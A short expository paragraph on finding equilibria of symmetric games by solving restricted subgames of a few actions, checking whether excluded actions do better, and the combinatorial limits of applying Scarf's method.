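A symmetric game with many actions may have an equilibrium that uses only a few of them. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman suggest solving the game restricted to some of the actions, then checking whether any excluded action would do better against the solution. If so, that action can replace a weaker one in the next attempt. Scarf's method can solve each restricted game if it has only three or four actions. But a game with 20 actions has 4,845 subsets of four, and its equilibria may all use more than four actions.
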